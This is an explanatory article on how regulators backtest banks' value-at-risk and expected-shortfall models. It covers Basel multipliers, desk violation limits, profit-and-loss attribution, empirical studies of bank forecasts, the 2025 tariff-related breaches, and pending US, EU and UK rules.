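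The Committee chose the multipliers to bring a deficient model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five violations in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. For normal losses, the 99% quantile is 1.13 times the 98% quantile, and five violations raise the multiplier by the same factor, from 1.50 to 1.70. The same calculation reproduces the rest of the scale almost exactly. For seven violations, it gives a factor of 1.22, which matches the increase for the bank in the running example.

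The Committee says that concern about fat tails was an important factor in choosing these increments, but the increments don't appear to reflect it. If losses follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the 99% quantile is 22% larger than the 98% quantile, compared with 13% for a normal distribution. The multiplier for five violations would then have to be about 1.83.

### Which profit and loss?

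A VaR model estimates how much the positions a bank holds in the evening could lose by the next evening. During the day, however, the bank's traders buy and sell, and the bank earns fees from clients. The result in its accounts therefore differs from the one the model was meant to forecast.

The Basel standard uses two definitions of profit and loss to deal with this:

- Hypothetical profit and loss revalues yesterday evening's positions at today's market prices, as if nobody had traded.
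- Actual profit and loss also includes trading during the day and new deals.

Hypothetical profit and loss gives the cleaner test of the model, but actual profit and loss can reveal risks the bank takes during the day that an end-of-day model misses.

Suppose the evening positions have normal losses with a standard deviation of €1 million, and the bank correctly reports a 99% VaR of €2.33 million. Trading during the day adds an independent result with a standard deviation of €0.5 million. Actual losses then exceed VaR on 1.9% of days, even though the model is correct.

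Fee income has the opposite effect and reduces the number of breaches. If the bank reports its 98% quantile as its 99% VaR and earns a steady €0.3 million a day in fees, its total result breaches the VaR on only 0.9% of days, compared with 2% without the fees. The Committee warns of this masking effect in its guidance, and the current standard excludes fees and commissions from both definitions, but many older records of bank trading results include them.

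The bank counts actual and hypothetical violations separately, and the higher count determines its zone. This makes the rule slightly stricter than the table suggests. If each count had a 10.8% chance of reaching five and the two were unrelated, at least one would reach five in about 20% of years. In practice the violations overlap heavily, so the true figure for an accurate model is between 10.8% and about 20%.

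A day also counts as a violation if the bank cannot calculate its VaR or its result. A supervisor may let a bank disregard a violation caused by a risk factor with too few observed prices to model, but only if the bank already holds separate capital for that factor that is larger than the whole loss. In the standard's example, a desk loses €1.5 million against a VaR of €1 million. Separate capital of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million excess but not the whole loss, so the violation still counts.

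### Why only one day ahead

Capital rules use longer horizons because a bank may need weeks to sell or hedge a position. But a large trading bank's portfolio changes a great deal within a few days, so the Committee concluded that backtesting a longer-horizon forecast against the bank's result over the same period would probably not be meaningful.

Hypothetical results could solve this problem by holding the positions fixed for ten days, but there would still be too few observations. A year of 250 trading days contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, so a correct 99% forecast would produce one violation every four years on average. A supervisor using Kupiec's test would need forty years of results to expect the ten violations that four years of daily data provide. Overlapping periods add observations but not much information, because neighbouring periods share most of their days.

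The one-day test therefore can't show whether the bank correctly extends its one-day risk estimate to longer horizons. If large losses tend to follow one another, a model with an accurate one-day VaR may still understate risk over several weeks.

### The limits for trading desks

Banks must also backtest each trading desk that uses an internal model, at both the 97.5% and the 99% level. If a desk has more than 12 violations at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within 12 months, the bank must move the capital calculation for all of that desk's positions straight from the internal model to the standardised approach, which uses risk weights set by regulators.

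These limits are generous, at nearly five times the average number of violations that correct forecasts produce. A desk with accurate forecasts has about a two-in-a-million chance of more than 12 violations in a year at the 99% level. According to the Committee's own error table, a desk whose 99% VaR is violated on 5% of days, five times the correct rate, has at most 12 violations in 51.8% of years.

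The second limit, 30 violations of the 97.5% VaR in a year, hardly helps. If losses are normal and the desk understates all of its VaRs by the same percentage, a 5% violation rate at the 99% level means its VaRs are 29% too low. Its losses then exceed its 97.5% VaR on 8.3% of days, or about 21 times a year. The desk has more than 30 of these violations in less than 2% of years, so it still keeps its model in about half of all years.

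A limit of 12 violations is far higher than needed to protect desks with accurate models, and it removes only models that are badly wrong. Some leniency is reasonable because a desk may hold only a few types of position, so one market event can cause several violations. Losing the model also has serious consequences for the desk, and a bank with fifty desks would lose several good models every year if each desk faced the bank-wide amber threshold.

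### Two portfolios with the same VaRs

Even perfect results at both levels would not show whether the ES forecasts are accurate. For example, suppose portfolio A has standard normal losses, and portfolio B has the same result as A on every day when A loses at most 2.33, the 99% VaR. On worse days, B's excess over 2.33 is ten times A's, so if A loses 2.50, B loses about 4.06.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
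|---|---|---|
| 97.5% VaR | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 99% VaR | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 97.5% ES | 2.34 | 3.56 |
| 99% ES | 2.67 | 5.72 |

The two portfolios have violations on the same days at both levels. If a bank holds portfolio B but reports the ES of portfolio A, its ES is 34% too low, but its violation counts are the same as a perfect model's, however many years of data are used. The ES tests described earlier can detect the error because they use the sizes of the losses, though they may need many years of data.

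The standard includes a second test for desks, called profit and loss attribution, which compares the hypothetical result with the result that the desk's risk model calculates from the same day's market movements. A large difference suggests that the model omits risk factors or values positions too crudely. A desk passes comfortably if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is below 0.09.

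Neither measure is very sensitive to errors in the tail. Over 250 days, each result moves a cumulative distribution by 0.004. Suppose the model calculates only half of the true loss on the six worst days, roughly the days that matter for 97.5% ES, and is exactly right on all others. The gap between the two distributions is then at most 0.024, well within the limit, and if those days remain the worst six in the same order, the rank correlation is 1. Even a much stricter attribution test would check only how the model values a portfolio after a market movement, not whether it gave such movements the right probability.

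The bank must document and explain every violation, so a supervisor can see how large the losses were. Banks may also run other statistical tests. But the size of a violation has no consequence under the rule itself.

### What banks' own forecasts looked like

Most evidence on VaR methods comes from simulations or from portfolios that researchers built. A few studies instead use banks' own forecasts for their trading books.

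Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, obtained daily 99% VaR forecasts and trading results from six large US banks, covering January 1998 to March 2000. The forecasts tended to be too high. Losses that exceeded VaR tended to cluster, and some exceeded it by a wide margin. The banks' forecasts were no better than those of a simple GARCH model fitted only to each bank's past trading results, even though the banks' models used information on every position in the portfolio.

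The most extreme result comes from Canada's six largest banks. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted the banks' daily figures from graphs in their annual reports. Over 7,354 trading days, losses exceeded the 99% VaR twice, a rate of 0.03%, where 74 violations were expected. They estimated that the banks overstated VaR by 19% to 79%. This is consistent with the violation rate, because if returns are normally distributed, VaR has to be about 50% too high to produce a rate that low.

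In *An Evaluation of Bank Measures for Market Risk Before, During and After the Financial Crisis*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2017) found that large banks' VaRs were again very conservative before the crisis. During the crisis, violations were far too frequent and clustered. A GARCH model fitted to the banks' trading results had fewer violations in the crisis, with no clustering, and was also more accurate before it.

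The last study changes how the other two should be read, because a bank with a long run of green years may simply have a VaR that is too high in calm markets, with no guarantee that it will be high enough in turbulent ones. A bank with no violations for three years and ten in a fourth, crisis year has a violation rate of exactly 1%. It would be in the green zone until the crisis and in the red zone by the end of it, when raising capital is hardest.

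These studies cover a small number of large banks in two countries, and banks have since changed their models. The banks' trading results could also include fees and gains or losses from trading during the day, which may explain some of the apparent caution in their forecasts. I put more weight on the pattern of too few violations followed by clusters than on any single violation rate.

### Why there are so few violations in calm years

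Fee income is one explanation. Pérignon and colleagues point to another, which is that banks underestimate diversification when they combine the VaRs of different business lines. Suppose two desks have independent, normally distributed losses with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each desk has a 99% VaR of 2.33. The two VaRs add up to 4.65, but the correct VaR for the combined losses is 3.29. Losses would exceed the sum on only one day in 2,000, even though each desk's forecast is correct.

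Models that adapt slowly also contribute. Historical simulation keeps a crisis in its data until the crisis drops out of the estimation window, so VaR stays high after markets have calmed down.

Pérignon and colleagues also mention deliberate caution. In the next table's calculations, the multiplier mostly discourages such caution, although many people assume the opposite. The table assumes that losses are normally distributed, that violations are independent, and that a bank misstates VaR and the ES used for capital by the same percentage. Capital is the average multiplier times the reported risk.

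| VaR and ES forecasts | Violation rate | Average multiplier | Capital compared with an accurate bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too high | 0.5% | 1.50 | 8% higher |
| Correct | 1% | 1.53 | – |
| 12% too low | 2% | 1.66 | 4% lower |
| 19% too low | 3% | 1.82 | 4% lower |
| 29% too low | 5% | 1.97 | 9% lower |

The multiplier offsets much, but not all, of the reduction in required capital that a bank gets by understating its risk. Because the multiplier is capped at 2.00, beyond a certain point a larger understatement reduces required capital further. Overstating risk raises the bank's capital requirement because the multiplier never falls below 1.50.

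If banks are cautious on purpose, the multiplier alone doesn't explain it. A supervisor can also withdraw permission to use the model, which is probably the stronger deterrent. *ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US Basel III Proposal* (2026), by three industry associations, reports estimates collected from the eight largest US banks. Under the proposed US rules, market-risk-weighted assets, which are used to calculate required capital, would rise by 89% if the banks used only the standardised approach and by 30% if they kept their current models. Losing all the models would therefore make the figure about 45% higher. The associations are lobbying for lower requirements, but it is not in dispute that losing the models would raise the figure.

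Violations also bring bad press and questions from supervisors. A bank might hold somewhat more capital to avoid both, particularly if it doubts that its model would remain accurate in a crisis.

### The violations of 2025

In April 2025, US tariff announcements caused large market movements, and several banks had VaR violations within weeks. *Barclays logs five VAR breaches amid tariff turmoil*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the bank's hypothetical losses exceeded its VaR twice in April and once each in May and June, and that its actual losses exceeded VaR once in May. The bank's model lost its green status for the first time since 2018.

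The five violations in the headline are the sum of actual and hypothetical violations. The Basel rule uses the higher of the two counts, which is four for that quarter and would still be in the green zone. The bank presumably had another hypothetical violation in the second half of 2024 that was still in the 12-month window. *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone* reports another in November, which left the total for the 250 trading days of 2025 at five.

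Five violations in a year are weak evidence against a model, but their timing is more informative. If the forecasts are correct, the chance of four or more violations in a given quarter is about 0.35%, so only 1.4% of years would contain such a quarter. This suggests that the bank's VaR didn't rise quickly enough in the spring, but the evidence comes from a single episode.

Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that US banks had more violations in the second quarter of 2025 than in any quarter since 2021. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had two each. Goldman lost $153 million and $142 million on its two days, and JPMorgan lost a combined $188 million.

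JPMorgan's multiplier rose to 3.5 after its third cluster of violations in a row. The older US rule still bases capital on VaR and uses a scale from 3 to 4, on which 3.5 corresponds to six violations in a year. Global Trading's sources point out that the multiplier follows automatically from the number of violations. Their account is more convincing than the publication's description of the increase as a Federal Reserve crackdown, because the rule requires no new judgement about the bank's traders. Bankers blamed market volatility. That is a poor defence because a VaR forecast is supposed to rise with volatility, although no model could have predicted the date and content of every announcement.

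### Where the new rules stand

Basel standards apply to banks only after national authorities adopt them, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all been slow to adopt the standards for trading risk.

US regulators published their second full Basel III endgame proposal on March 19, 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), ES would replace VaR as the basis for modelled capital, but VaR would remain in the backtest. Simpson Thacher's memo *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that banks would compare each desk's VaR with actual and hypothetical results over a rolling 250 days, with limits on violations at more than one confidence level. A desk that fails would move to the standardised approach as soon as the regulators complete their quarterly review.

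The proposal is more lenient about profit and loss attribution. The test results would have no automatic consequences for the first three years, and EY's *US Basel III proposal* notes that regulators dropped the rank correlation that was in their 2023 version. That would leave only the comparison of the two distributions, which a model could pass even if it produced gains and losses of the right sizes on the wrong days.

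Regulators and industry associations also disagree about the multiplier for reasons that have little to do with backtesting. The proposal would require extra capital for some risk factors with few observed prices. As one alternative, regulators suggested including these factors in the ordinary ES calculation and raising the multiplier to 1.70. The industry associations want 1.57, which they estimate would have the same effect on capital as assuming that banks need somewhat longer to sell the affected positions. Either figure would give a bank with no violations a multiplier above the Basel minimum of 1.50.

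The comment period ended on June 18, 2026. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that the proposal contained no deadline, which makes it hard for risk departments to get money and staff for the work. The industry associations asked for a start no earlier than January 2028. They also want banks to be able to use internally approved models for the first 18 months without waiting for regulators to approve them.

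Europe settled the statistical part earlier. The EBA's *Final draft RTS on Backtesting and PLA requirements* (2020) keeps both actual and hypothetical results, for individual desks and for the whole bank. The start date has been harder to settle. The new trading rules come from the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the Basel reform that introduced ES. In June 2025, the European Commission postponed them to January 2027, largely because of uncertainty about the United States. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that the US proposal left out the output floor for banks' markets businesses, and that this was already prompting calls for similar relief in the EU. The floor limits how far internal models can reduce capital. Wilkes's *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (2026) reports that by May the Commission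 was planning permanent changes, with work to begin later in the year.

In July 2025, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to start most of its Basel package in January 2027 but delay the new internal-models rules for trading risk until January 2028. It, too, wanted to see what the United States would do.
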